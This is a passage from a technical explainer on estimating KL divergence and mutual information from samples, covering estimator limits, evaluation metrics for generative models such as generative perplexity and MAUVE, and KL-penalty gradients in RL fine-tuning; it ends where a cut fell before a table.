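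The proof extends this to any distribution by constructing a new one that keeps the probabilities of the kN² most likely outcomes, where k is a free parameter, and spreads the remaining probability evenly over another kN² outcomes. The new distribution has at most 2kN² outcomes, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²). Each of the rarer outcomes has probability at most 1/(kN²) under either distribution, so N samples are unlikely to contain any of them twice. If none repeats, the pattern of counts does not distinguish the two distributions. The lower bound is therefore at most ln(2kN²) with probability at least 1 − δ − 1.01/k. For a million samples and k = 20, this limit is 31.3 nats.

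A high-confidence lower bound on KL(p||q) computed from N samples of q can rarely exceed ln N, even if p is known completely. The proof replaces q with a mixture that draws from q with probability 1 − 1/N and from p with probability 1/N. The mixture gives every outcome at least 1/N of its probability under p, so the log-ratio, and therefore KL(p||mixture), is at most ln N. With probability at least 1/4, all N draws from the mixture come from q. A lower bound that fails on the mixture with probability at most δ can therefore exceed ln N on samples from q with probability at most 4δ.

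A million samples can thus guarantee a lower bound of at most 13.8 nats, even if the true KL is 500. Guaranteeing a lower bound of 100 nats would take at least e^100 (about 3 × 10^43) samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) states the same limit for when both distributions are available only as samples.

### When only p is unknown

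The ln N limit does not apply if q reports probabilities and only p is limited to samples, as when p is human text and q a language model. A second language model r then gives a lower bound through the identity

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbf{E}_p\Big[\ln\frac{r(x)}{q(x)}\Big]+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,r).$$

The last term is never negative, so the average of ln(r/q) over the text, which equals q's loss minus r's, is a lower bound on q's divergence from the text. If q's loss is 3 nats per token and r's is 2.5, the divergence is at least 0.5 nats per token.

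*Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues, 2026) studies averages of this kind. It proves that the width of a distribution-free confidence interval from N samples is usually at least 2/N times the average of KL(r||q) and KL(q||r). If that average is 100 nats and N is 1,000, the minimum width is 0.2 nats, which is much less restrictive than the ln N limit.

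An upper bound on the divergence from human text is much harder to get, because it requires a lower bound on the text's entropy. If q has a log loss of 300 nats on each 100-token passage, a million passages aren't enough to guarantee a divergence below about 269 nats, even if q matches the text distribution exactly. McAllester and Stratos note that a lower bound on the entropy would prove that no future model, however intelligent, could have an average log loss below that bound.

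### Variational estimators

Variational estimators use the same identity when q provides only samples. They construct r from q and an arbitrary function f, setting r(x) = q(x)e^{f(x)}/Z, where Z is the average of e^f under q. The unknown q(x) then cancels from the log-ratio, leaving the Donsker-Varadhan bound:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\ge\mathbf{E}_p[f(x)]-\ln\mathbf{E}_q[e^{f(x)}].$$

The two sides are equal if f is the true log-ratio plus any constant. For the 90% and 60% coins, a rough guess of f = 0.2 for heads and f = −0.7 for tails gives a bound of 0.181 nats, while the true divergence is 0.226 nats.

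In practice f is a neural network, called the critic. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw samples from p and from q.
2. Have the critic compute a number f(x) for each sample.
3. Adjust the critic's weights to increase the average of f over p's samples minus the log of the average of e^f over q's samples.
4. Report the value of this difference, preferably on new samples.

The best-known version is MINE (mutual information neural estimation). The inequality holds for true averages, but step 4 uses sample averages. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair et al., 2019) points out that the resulting estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

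Most of the trouble comes from outcomes that q produces so rarely that its sample may miss them. Suppose f is 50 on everything p produces and 0 on all of a million samples from q. The estimate is 50 nats. But q might produce outcomes with f = 50 once in a million draws, and a sample of that size would miss them 37% of the time. The average of e^f under q would then be about e^50/10^6, and the true bound would be only 13.8 nats, which is again ln N. The paper that introduced MINE claimed that the number of samples needed grows only polynomially. McAllester and Stratos traced the claim to an error in the proof, which applied Hoeffding's inequality with the range of f instead of the range of e^f.

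A variant called NWJ, after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, replaces the logarithm with a straight line that lies above it:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\ge\mathbf{E}_p[f(x)]-\mathbf{E}_q[e^{f(x)-1}].$$

Estimates of the right-hand side on new samples are unbiased, so on average they are at or below the true KL, but their variance can be very large. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, prove that even with a perfect critic, the variance is at least (e^KL − 1)/n for n samples from q. A standard error of 0.1 nats therefore requires at least 86,000 samples at a KL of 6.76 nats and 5 × 10^10 at 20 nats.

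### The contrastive bound

Most research on these estimators concerns mutual information, a KL divergence that can be estimated using only a set of data pairs (x, y). The original pairs are samples from the joint distribution, and shuffling the y values among them gives samples in which x and y are independent.

The contrastive bound, usually called InfoNCE, takes a batch of K pairs and tests how well the critic matches each x with its own y:

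$$\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K\ln\frac{e^{f(x_i,y_i)}}{\frac1K\sum_{j}e^{f(x_i,y_j)}}.$$

The numerator is also one of the K terms in the denominator's sum, so the fraction can't exceed K and the estimate can't exceed ln K. Poole and colleagues were the first to prove that the estimate's average value is a true lower bound on mutual information. The estimate varies little between batches, but a batch of K = 128 limits it to 4.85 nats. Larger batches raise the limit slowly, and the number of pairs to score grows with K².

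McAllester and Stratos compared the methods on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussians with known mutual information. They trained each for 3,000 steps on batches of 128 and used the known answer to choose its settings, so these are best cases:

| True value (nats) | Donsker-Varadhan | NWJ | Contrastive | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.72 | 1.99 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 10.27 | 9.25 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
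| 106.29 | 61.96 | 50.46 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

The last column shows their own method. It fits one model to x alone and another to x given y, then subtracts the second model's loss from the first's. Each loss is an ordinary average, so a moderate sample is enough to estimate it well. But each loss overestimates the corresponding entropy, so the difference can be above or below the true value. In this experiment, the fitted models were Gaussians of the right form, but logistic models, which had the wrong form, did almost as well.

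With language and translation models, the method estimated 54.7 bits of mutual information between English sentences and their German translations. For shuffled pairs, which share no information, the estimate was −2.6 bits.

The accuracy of this approach depends on how well the fitted models learn the distributions. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) finds that next-token distributions are harder to learn when many continuations are plausible, so errors are probably largest for open-ended text.

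### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

A classifier trained to distinguish samples of p from samples of q also learns the log-ratio. For the coins, with equal numbers of flips from each, a head comes from p with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. The log-odds are ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405, which equals the log-ratio for heads, ln(0.9/0.6). Averaging the classifier's log-odds over samples from p therefore estimates KL(p||q).

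Ghimire, Masoomi and Dy, in *Reliable Estimation of KL Divergence using a Discriminator*, divide the error in a classifier-based estimate into three parts: the classifier may be unable to represent the true log-ratio, it is trained on a finite sample, and the final average is also taken over a finite sample. They found that estimates from unconstrained neural networks fluctuated widely or blew up during training, and that penalising the network's complexity reduced the variance.

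A large KL also causes a problem called the density chasm. If the true log-ratio at a point is 20, a classifier that outputs 10 already assigns the point to p with 99.995% confidence. Correcting the output would lower the training loss there by only 0.00005, so training barely corrects the 10-nat error. *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) lists several recent methods that address this problem, including a chain of classifiers over intermediate distributions between p and q. Each classifier has a small log-ratio to learn, and the log-ratios add up to the total. But the KL estimate averages that total over samples from p, and Amalanshu and colleagues note that these may look nothing like the training data of classifiers further along the chain.

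Another option is to compare p with an equal mixture of p and q rather than with q, as *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) does. The ratio of p to the mixture never exceeds 2, so it is much easier to estimate than p/q. However, the KL from p to the mixture is at most 0.693 nats, so it barely distinguishes a KL(p||q) of 20 nats from one of 200.

### Tests on images, 2019 to 2026

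The true mutual information between real images is usually unknown, so Song and Ermon proposed three consistency tests in 2019. An estimator should return zero for independent variables. Processing the data should never increase the estimate, and adding a processed copy to the original data should leave the estimate unchanged. The estimate for two independent pairs drawn from the same distribution should be twice the estimate for one pair.

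None of the estimators Song and Ermon tried passed all three tests on images. Methods that fit generative models failed the first two when the mutual information was low, and methods based on critics failed the third when it was high. Song and Ermon also proposed SMILE, which limits the effect of extreme critic values on the second term of the Donsker-Varadhan bound, reducing the variance but adding bias. *DEMI* (2020) repeated the tests on handwritten digits and found that SMILE without the limit still varied widely.

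Neural estimators can now be accurate with little data if the dependence between the variables is simple. The procedure in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) stops training when the estimate on held-out data peaks, and extrapolates from subsets of different sizes to unlimited data. It recovered almost exactly 4 bits from 256 synthetic pairs of 500-dimensional variables that shared 4 bits through 10 hidden dimensions. For noisy pictures of the same digit, which share log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, it gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 pairs.

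When Abdelaleem and colleagues spread the same 4 bits of mutual information over 100 or 500 hidden dimensions, even 100,000 pairs were not enough for an accurate estimate. They conclude that the number of hidden dimensions matters more than the number of measured ones. At 8 bits, the contrastive estimate levelled off near its limit of 7 bits and ordinary SMILE gave a value far too high, but a version of SMILE with a regularised critic was accurate.

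*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) ran a broader comparison and found no method that was best everywhere. Nearest-neighbour methods beat critics on low-dimensional data and needed much less computation. For pairs of raw digit images sharing 2.3 nats, MINE was off by 0.40 nats and NWJ by 1.36. On photographs that another network had compressed to 16 numbers each, both were within 0.03 nats of the true value. One nearest-neighbour method was within 0.01 nats on the same data, while another missed all the shared information.

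More data does not remove every source of error. Two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.999999 have a mutual information of 6.56 nats, but changing the correlation by one millionth could make the mutual information infinite. Foresti and colleagues note that a difference of one millionth is about the precision of 32-bit arithmetic.

### Guarantees and accurate estimates

Neural estimates can be accurate above the limits that McAllester and Stratos proved, because those proofs rely on distributions with hidden irregularities, such as a rare component that no sample reveals, and smoothness assumptions exclude these. In *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences*, Sreekumar and Goldfeld (2021) prove that if the log-ratio is smooth enough and the data lie in a bounded region, the error of a neural estimator with enough units shrinks like 1/√n for n samples. This rate does not get worse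 with dimension, and no method can improve on it.

The error at a given n also depends on the constant multiplying the rate, which varies with the distributions. Sreekumar and Goldfeld use a bound closely related to NWJ, so Song and Ermon's variance result suggests that this constant can grow exponentially with the KL. At 20 nats, the initial error may be enormous, even though quadrupling the sample still halves it.

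Diffusion-based estimators avoid averaging exponentials. They add noise to samples from both distributions in small steps and train a network to estimate the score, the gradient of the log-density, at each noise level t. With g(t) as the rate at which noise is added, the KL is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\int_0^T\frac{g(t)^2}{2}\,\mathbf{E}_{p_t}\big\|\nabla\ln p_t-\nabla\ln q_t\big\|^2dt+\mathrm{KL}(p_T\,\|\,q_T),$$

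and the last term is small once noise has covered most of the original difference. The estimate depends on how well the network learns the scores, which is harder when densities have sharp edges. It also misses any information that disappears at the lowest noise level the network sees.

Foresti and colleagues tested an estimator of this type, MINDE-C, on pairs of 64-dimensional variables with a mutual information of 128 nats, using 100,000 training pairs. It estimated about 100 nats when the variables were Gaussian. They then converted each coordinate to a uniform distribution, a reversible change that leaves the mutual information unchanged, and the estimate fell to 50 nats. A distribution-free lower bound from 100,000 pairs would be valid for both versions, but McAllester and Stratos's theorem implies that it would almost never exceed 28 nats.

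## How have bad estimates misled claims about model quality?

Researchers often rank generative models by held-out log-likelihood, the average log-probability that a model gives to data outside its training set. This is the same as ranking them by KL divergence from the data. If P is the data distribution and A and B are two models, the entropy of P appears in both divergences and cancels:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,B)-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,A)=\mathbf{E}_P[\ln A(x)]-\mathbf{E}_P[\ln B(x)].$$

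If model A averages a log-likelihood of −300 nats per passage and model B averages −310, A is 10 nats closer to the data in KL divergence, even though neither divergence is known. An error in either log-likelihood shifts this difference by the same amount. If the estimate for A is 15 nats too low, B appears to be 5 nats closer.

Researchers can compute exact probabilities for autoregressive models and normalizing flows, so only sampling error affects the rankings of these models. For GANs, variational autoencoders and diffusion models, researchers have had to use substitutes, some of which ranked models in the wrong order.

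### Kernel density scores for images

In the early 2010s, the usual substitute for image models was a kernel density estimate, also called a Parzen window estimate. *Bounding the Test Log-Likelihood of Generative Models* (2013) describes the procedure:

1. Generate a set of images from the model.
2. Centre a narrow Gaussian on each image and average the Gaussians to get a density.
3. Compute the log-density of the test images.

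For N generated images and kernel width σ, the estimated density of a test image x is

$$\hat p(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mathcal N(x;\,x_i,\,\sigma^2 I).$$

The resulting scores can be positive because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. Pixel values are whole numbers, so a model could raise its score without limit by putting ever narrower spikes of density on those numbers. Researchers prevent this by adding a little uniform noise to the pixels.

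Most papers used 10,000 generated images. An image from MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, and with that many dimensions, 10,000 images are too few to include a close match for every plausible digit. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) tested the method on patches of only 6 by 6 pixels, using a Gaussian model with a known log-likelihood. Even with a very large number of samples, the estimate was far from the true value.

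The scores could still have been useful if they had ranked models correctly. To test this, Theis and colleagues added a deliberately trivial model. They used k-means to group the MNIST training images into 10,000 clusters, and the model outputs one of the cluster averages at random.

| Source of the 10,000 images | Score (nats) |
|---|---|
| Stacked contractive autoencoder | 121 |
| Deep belief network | 138 |
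| Moment matching network | 147 |
| Deep generative stochastic network | 214 |
| Early diffusion model | 220 |
| GAN | 225 |
| Real training images | 243 |
| Moment matching network with an autoencoder | 282 |
| k-means averages | 313 |

The k-means model scored 70 nats higher than real images. But it gives probability zero to every image outside its list of 10,000, so its true log-likelihood is minus infinity and the KL divergence from the data to it is infinite.

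The trivial model scores higher because an average of similar digits tends to be closer to a new digit than any one of them is. If six digits and a new one differ from a common centre only by independent noise, the expected squared distance from the new digit to the average of the six is 42% smaller than to any one of the six. Kernel scores depend only on these distances, so blurry averages score higher than varied, real digits.

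Theis and colleagues advised researchers to avoid the method, but some continued to use it. *Unpriortized Autoencoder For Image Generation* (2019) fitted Gaussians to 10,000 generated images and reported the highest log-likelihood so far on a dataset of faces.

### A better estimate, and a way to check it

Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, replaced kernel scores with a method called annealed importance sampling. They first had to give GANs a density. A GAN that turns 10 random numbers into an image can produce only a 10-dimensional surface within the 784-dimensional space of images, and almost every test image lies off that surface. Wu and colleagues therefore added Gaussian noise to the generator's output, which kernel scores do implicitly. If f(z) is the image that the generator makes from random input z, the density becomes

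$$p(x)=\mathbf{E}_{z}\big[\mathcal N(x;\,f(z),\,\sigma^2 I)\big].$$

A kernel score estimates this average by drawing z at random from the prior (the generator's input distribution), but hardly any draws give an image near x. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's threshold for importance sampling, a million draws are enough only if the KL divergence from the posterior (the distribution of z given x) to the prior is below about 14 nats.

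Annealed importance sampling, which Radford Neal introduced in 2001, moves from the prior to the posterior in many small steps. The intermediate distributions are proportional to p(z)p(x|z)^β, where β rises from 0 to 1:

1. Draw z from the prior and set a weight to 1.
2. Raise β slightly, by Δβ, and multiply the weight by p(x|z)^Δβ.
3. Change z through random moves that leave the new intermediate distribution unchanged.
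4. Repeat the previous two steps until β reaches 1.

The average final weight over several runs is an unbiased estimate of p(x). Wu and colleagues used 16 runs per image and 10,000 intermediate distributions.

The logarithm of an unbiased estimate is too low on average, because the logarithm curves downwards. It can be too high by chance, but the probability of overshooting by b nats or more is at most e^(−b), which is below 1% for 5 nats. The log estimate is therefore a lower bound with high probability. But it may be far too low even when repeated runs agree, because they may all miss the same region of z.

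Bidirectional Monte Carlo adds an upper bound on log p(x) by running the same steps backwards from an exact posterior sample (Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams, 2015, *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*). The average weight is then an unbiased estimate of 1/p(x), so the implied log p(x) is too high on average. With enough intermediate steps, the upper and lower bounds meet.

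Exact posterior samples are normally as hard to get as the likelihood itself, but we get one whenever we simulate data. If we draw z from the prior and generate x from it, z is an exact sample from the posterior given x. We have no such z for a real image, so Grosse and colleagues present the bracket on simulated data as a rough indication of accuracy on real data, not a guarantee.

Wu and colleagues compared the methods on six MNIST models. They trained two variational autoencoders (VAEs), two GANs and two moment matching networks, which learn to match chosen statistics of the data. One model of each kind had 10 random inputs and the other had 50. The kernel scores used a million generated images.

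| Model | Annealed importance sampling | Kernel density | Bracket on simulated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, 50 inputs | 991.4 | 351.2 | 1.5 |
| GAN, 50 inputs | 627.3 | 300.3 | 10.0 |
| Moment matching, 50 inputs | 593.5 | 277.2 | 1.1 |
| VAE, 10 inputs | 705.4 | 408.7 | 0.8 |
| GAN, 10 inputs | 328.8 | 259.7 | 0.9 |
| Moment matching, 10 inputs | 346.7 | 262.7 | 0.6 |

All figures are in nats, and the last column is the distance between the upper and lower bounds. The smaller VAE scored 57 nats higher than the larger one under kernel density estimation, but 286 nats lower under annealed importance sampling. Both methods give lower bounds, so the higher estimate for each model is almost certainly more accurate. The kernel density score was therefore about 640 nats too low for the larger VAE and at least 69 nats too low for the smaller GAN. For one moment matching network, the kernel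 density score also levelled off during training while the annealed importance sampling estimate was still rising.

The larger VAE's lead of 364 nats over the larger GAN might have come from the added Gaussian noise, which suits VAEs because they train with it. Wu and colleagues checked by choosing the best noise level separately for each image, which raised the GAN's score by only 79 to 91 nats. The GAN also produced digits in the wrong proportions, with 37 ones and a single two among 100 samples, but this explains little of the gap because making a digit ten times too rare lowers the score by at most ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats. The GANs also failed to reproduce some real digits when Wu and colleagues searched for inputs that would generate them, so the models were probably missing whole styles of handwriting. Looking at samples would not have revealed this, because the two GANs' samples looked about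 equally good despite a difference of almost 300 nats in their scores.

### Subtracting one lower bound from another

The comparison between the VAE and the GAN is persuasive, but it isn't a proof, because the difference between two lower bounds is not a bound on the difference. Write each reported bound L as the true log-likelihood ℓ minus a gap g that is never negative. Then

$$L_A-L_B=(\ell_A-\ell_B)-(g_A-g_B),$$

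and the difference between the gaps can have either sign. If A has a true value of −100 and a gap of 30, while B has a true value of −110 and a gap of 5, the reported bounds are −130 and −115. B seems 15 nats better but is 10 nats worse. The kernel scores for the two VAEs went wrong in the same way, with gaps of about 640 and 297 nats.

The evidence lower bound (ELBO) of a VAE or diffusion model has this problem too. *Generative Frontiers* (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2026) points out that the gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood varies with both the model and the approximate posterior used to compute it. *Open CDLM* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same two reported bounds are consistent with either model being better. If a diffusion model's lower bound is above an autoregressive model's exact log-likelihood, however, the diffusion model does have the higher likelihood,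 while a bound below that value leaves the comparison inconclusive.

A reported bound can also change while the model stays the same. Jiang and colleagues evaluated LangFlow, a diffusion language model, by its perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. Narrowing the approximate posterior by 1% raised the reported perplexity from 34.7 to 37.4. None of the widths they tried gave a better bound than the default, but this doesn't show that the gap is small, because the approximate posterior could still be centred in the wrong place, and adjusting its width wouldn't reveal that.

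Averaging more importance weights inside the logarithm tightens the bound on the log-likelihood, but only if the weights are exact. For some diffusion models, the log-weights are noisy estimates. If the noise is Gaussian with variance 10, averaging more weights eventually raises the result 5 nats above the true log-likelihood, even when the original gap was zero, and the rising curve looks just like a bound becoming tighter.

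Even an exact log-likelihood would be a poor guide to how good a model's outputs look. Theis and colleagues give the example of a model that uses an excellent generator 1% of the time and outputs noise the other 99%. Its log-likelihood is at most ln 100 = 4.6 nats below the excellent generator's, whereas models of small colour photographs can differ by thousands of nats. Conversely, a model that reproduces its training images has perfect samples but a terrible log-likelihood. Researchers who care about the outputs therefore have good reason to score them directly.

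### Generative perplexity

For diffusion language models, the standard score of this kind is generative perplexity. Researchers sample texts from the model and compute their perplexity under a separate autoregressive "judge", usually GPT-2 Large. If G is the distribution of the generated texts, R is the judge and every text has n tokens,

$$n\ln(\text{generative perplexity})=\mathbf{E}_G[-\ln R(x)]=\mathrm{KL}(G\,\|\,R)+H(G),$$

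where H(G) is the entropy of the generated texts. This has the same form as the cross-entropy on held-out data, with one important difference. On held-out data, the entropy term belongs to the data and is the same for every model. Here it belongs to the model under test, so a model can lower its score either by moving closer to the judge or by producing less varied text.

For an extreme example, let the judge be the coin from the first section that lands heads 90% of the time. A generator that copies the judge exactly has a KL of zero, so its cross-entropy is the judge's own entropy, 0.325 nats. A generator that always outputs heads has a KL of 0.105 nats and zero entropy, so its cross-entropy is 0.105 nats. Its perplexity is 1.11, lower than the perfect copy's 1.38.

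The direction of the divergence also matters, because KL(G||R) averages over generated texts and can stay small even when the generator never writes about most subjects. Held-out log-likelihood would fall sharply in that case because it averages over real texts.

Papers published before late 2024 reported that masked diffusion models overtook autoregressive ones on generative perplexity if they used enough sampling steps. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) traced this result to rounding. A masked diffusion model starts with a sequence of blanks, and at each step every blank either stays blank or receives a token. The code adds a random number to the log-probability of each option and picks the option with the largest total. The random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, which has no upper limit. In exact arithmetic, this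 method picks each option with the right probability. In 32-bit arithmetic, the random numbers can't exceed 16.6, and rare tokens often need a larger one to be chosen.

In the first of 2,048 steps, a blank has a 1 in 2,048 chance of being filled. A token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 should therefore be chosen about once in 20 million draws. Zheng and colleagues derived a formula for the effect of the limit, and it predicts that this token is chosen at only about 30% of the correct rate. A token with a probability of 1% is chosen only about 1% less often than it should be. The effect is similar to lowering the temperature, which makes probable tokens even more probable. More steps make it worse because each token's chance per step gets smaller.

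| Arithmetic, 2,048 steps | Unigram entropy | Generative perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate 64-bit | 5.66 | 126.11 |
| Standard 32-bit | 5.17 | 31.24 |
| 64-bit with the 32-bit limit imposed | 5.12 | 28.64 |

Unigram entropy is the entropy of token frequencies within each text, averaged over texts. Each row comes from only eight texts, but the last row shows that limiting the random numbers is enough to cause the whole effect. With 50,000 steps, the 32-bit sampler reached a perplexity below 15 by generating passages that consisted mostly of the word "lane". Zheng and colleagues corrected the arithmetic in a larger comparison and found perplexities of around 100 for the diffusion models and below 40 for the autoregressive model.

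### Reporting entropy as well

Papers now commonly report unigram entropy next to generative perplexity. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026), for example, plots one against the other. Pynadath and colleagues recommend plotting a curve for each model by varying the temperature, then comparing models at the same entropy. They show that small temperature changes can completely change the ranking of three diffusion models even when every unigram entropy stays within a plausible range. On the full curves, the Duo model did best at the entropy of real text, and the CANDI model did best at the perplexity of real text.

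If two generators have the same entropy H(G), the one with the lower generative perplexity has the lower KL(G||R). But Pynadath and colleagues have to assume that unigram entropy ranks generators in the same order as H(G), and that assumption can be badly wrong. Unigram entropy measures variety within a text, while H(G) also depends on variety between texts. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the 32-bit error lowered the cross-entropy by 1.40 nats per token and the unigram entropy by only 0.49.

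Jiang and colleagues copied a single real passage 512 times and compared the copies with 512 different real passages. The copies scored better on both generative perplexity (6.43 versus 15.14, where lower is better) and unigram entropy (5.74 versus 5.44 nats, where higher is better), even though they were all identical.

Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, got good scores with nonsense text. One of their generators lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency, then repeats the list. Its generative perplexity was 19.6 and its unigram entropy was 5.93 nats. Plaid, a diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters, did worse on both measures, with a perplexity of 20.7 and an entropy of 5.32 nats. Because the list generator's output never changes, H(G) is zero and its entire cross-entropy, about 3,050 nats over 1,024 tokens, is divergence. Plaid's total cross-entropy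 is about 3,100 nats, but an unknown and probably large part of that comes from legitimate variety in its text, not divergence.

Subtracting H(G) would solve the problem, but estimating the entropy of long texts from samples is subject to the limits that McAllester and Stratos proved. Franca and Tong suggest also measuring entropy across texts at each position, which is zero for the repeated list. This doesn't detect a generator that writes half a text at random and then repeats it. They recommend reporting it with unigram entropy, pairwise preferences from a language model, and several measures that compare whole collections of texts. The preferences can't replace the other measures, because any score that averages over individual texts is highest for a generator that always outputs the single highest-scoring text.

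Published scores for the same model still differ widely. Jiang and colleagues report a generative perplexity of 42.3 and a unigram entropy of 5.28 for MDLM, a masked diffusion model, sampled with 1,024 steps. Franca and Tong report 110.5 and 5.64 with the same number of steps. The two papers nearly agree on the autoregressive baseline's perplexity, at 35.4 and 35.3, so MDLM's perplexity is close to the baseline's in the first paper and about three times as high in the second. Sampling in 32-bit arithmetic or at a lower temperature would produce the pattern in the first paper, where both perplexity and entropy are lower.

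### MAUVE

Krishna Pillutla and colleagues introduced MAUVE in 2021 to compare a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones. Because it looks at whole collections, it can detect a generator that repeats itself. The calculation has four steps:

1. Turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, using a language model such as GPT-2.
2. Group the embeddings of all the texts into clusters, typically several hundred.
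3. Count how often human and generated texts fall in each cluster, which gives two distributions, p and q.
4. Compare p and q with a range of mixtures of the two.

With r = λp + (1−λ)q for the mixture and s for a scaling constant, each λ between 0 and 1 gives a point

$$\big(e^{-s\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,r)},\;e^{-s\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,r)}\big).$$

These points trace a curve called a divergence frontier. KL(p||r) is large when human texts fall in clusters that the generator misses, and KL(q||r) is large when the generator produces many texts in clusters that contain few human ones. Neither can be infinite, because the mixture r gives some probability to every cluster that p or q does. MAUVE is the area under the curve, which is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for very different ones.

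In theory, MAUVE estimates this area for the distributions over texts, but in practice it uses the distributions over clusters. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022) show in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* that the two can give very different answers. The clustered KL leaves out all differences within clusters, so by the chain rule it is never larger than the KL between the text distributions. In their setup, with 5,000 texts from each source and one extra count per cluster to avoid zeros, the clustered KL can't exceed ln 5,001, or about 8.5 nats, however different the texts are.

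Pimentel and colleagues also tested how well each approximation recovers the probabilities that GPT-2 gives to its own outputs. Estimates from simple models based on sequences of five words correlated strongly with the true probabilities, but estimates from the clusters correlated negatively with them for all four sizes of GPT-2.

But divergences computed from clusters agreed better with human ratings of text quality than those computed from the five-word models. Pimentel and colleagues found this for all five divergences they tested, including both directions of KL and the area that MAUVE uses, across eight text generators (the four GPT-2 sizes, each with two sampling methods). KL from the generator to human text agreed slightly better with the ratings than MAUVE's area did, so the clustering accounts for most of MAUVE's success.

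An accurate KL from human text would have been a poor measure of quality here. Four of the eight generators used nucleus sampling, which never picks the least likely tokens. This usually improves the text but makes the KL infinite. The clustered estimate is finite because it leaves out the differences that make the accurate KL infinite.

Because of the same insensitivity, the estimates miss some real defects. When Pimentel and colleagues deleted every "a", "an" and "the" from human texts, the clustered divergences hardly changed, and the damaged texts still scored better than the output of the largest GPT-2. Cutting the texts to a third of their length had a bigger effect. Jiang and colleagues found similar failures when they tested MAUVE on 128-token passages. Real text scored 0.960, and one passage repeated 512 times scored 0.004. Replacing 13 tokens in the middle of every passage with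 words from an unrelated one left the score at 0.958, but doubling the spaces between words reduced it to 0.073.

Model rankings can depend heavily on the embedding. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) reports poor results with representations based on short word sequences. Franca and Tong found that MAUVE and three other measures gave nearly the same ranking when they shared an embedding, but changing the embedding moved one diffusion model from second place to ninth.

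MAUVE can therefore be useful for ranking generators without accurately estimating any divergence between their texts. The evidence for such a score is its agreement with human ratings, and that evidence covers only generators similar to the ones people rated, which in Pimentel and colleagues' study were eight versions of GPT-2 writing English. A new kind of generator might fail in ways the embedding ignores, for example by writing fluent openings and garbled middles, and we would need new ratings before relying on the score for it. A small clustered KL also gives no upper limit on the KL between the texts, so we can't use it in Pinsker's inequality to bound how often two generators behave differently.

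## What goes wrong when a KL estimate steers training?

The KL divergence from the reference model logged during training can be accurate even when the penalty meant to limit that divergence has no effect. The log records the estimate's value, but training uses its gradient, which is how the value changes with the model's parameters. A formula that is correct for one can be wrong for the other.

Reinforcement learning (RL) for language models usually tries to maximise

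$$\mathbf{E}_p[R(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

Here p is the model in training, q is the reference model and R is the reward, for example 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible p is proportional to q(x)e^{R(x)/β}, so a smaller β lets p move further from q.

For example, let q be the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, with a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If β is 0.558, the reward multiplies the odds of heads by 6, from 1.5 to 9, so training should converge to a coin that lands heads 90% of the time.

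### The missing half of the gradient

A change in the parameters affects the KL in two ways. It changes the log-ratio of each outcome, and it changes how often p produces that outcome. If k(x) is an unbiased estimator of the KL, the product rule gives one term for each:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\,\nabla k(x)+\sum_x k(x)\,\nabla p(x).$$

Most training code computes gradients by automatic differentiation, which treats the sampled outputs as fixed. If developers add βk to the loss (the quantity that training minimises), they get only the first term. If they subtract βk from the reward, the RL algorithm treats k as a fixed score and changes how often each output occurs, which gives only the second term. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) reports that several open-source projects and papers differentiate the estimate directly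 and so generally get the wrong gradient.

For k1, the log-ratio L, the first term is always zero. The reference does not depend on the parameters, so ∇k1 is ∇log p, and

$$\sum_x p(x)\,\nabla\log p(x)=\sum_x\nabla p(x)=\nabla 1=0.$$

Differentiating k1 in the loss therefore adds noise to the gradient but applies no constraint on average. The whole KL gradient comes from the second term, so k1 works correctly in the reward.

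k2 is L²/2, and its gradient is L∇log p. The average of this under p is the sum of L∇p, which is the second term for k1 and therefore the correct gradient. So k2 works in the loss, even though its value is biased.

The gradient of k3 is (1 − q/p)∇log p. The 1 averages to zero as before, leaving

$$-\sum_x q(x)\,\nabla\log p(x)=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

An unbiased estimate of one divergence thus has the gradient of the divergence in the opposite direction. The table shows the effect on the coin, giving derivatives with respect to p's probability of heads when that probability is 90%. The correct value is 1.79.

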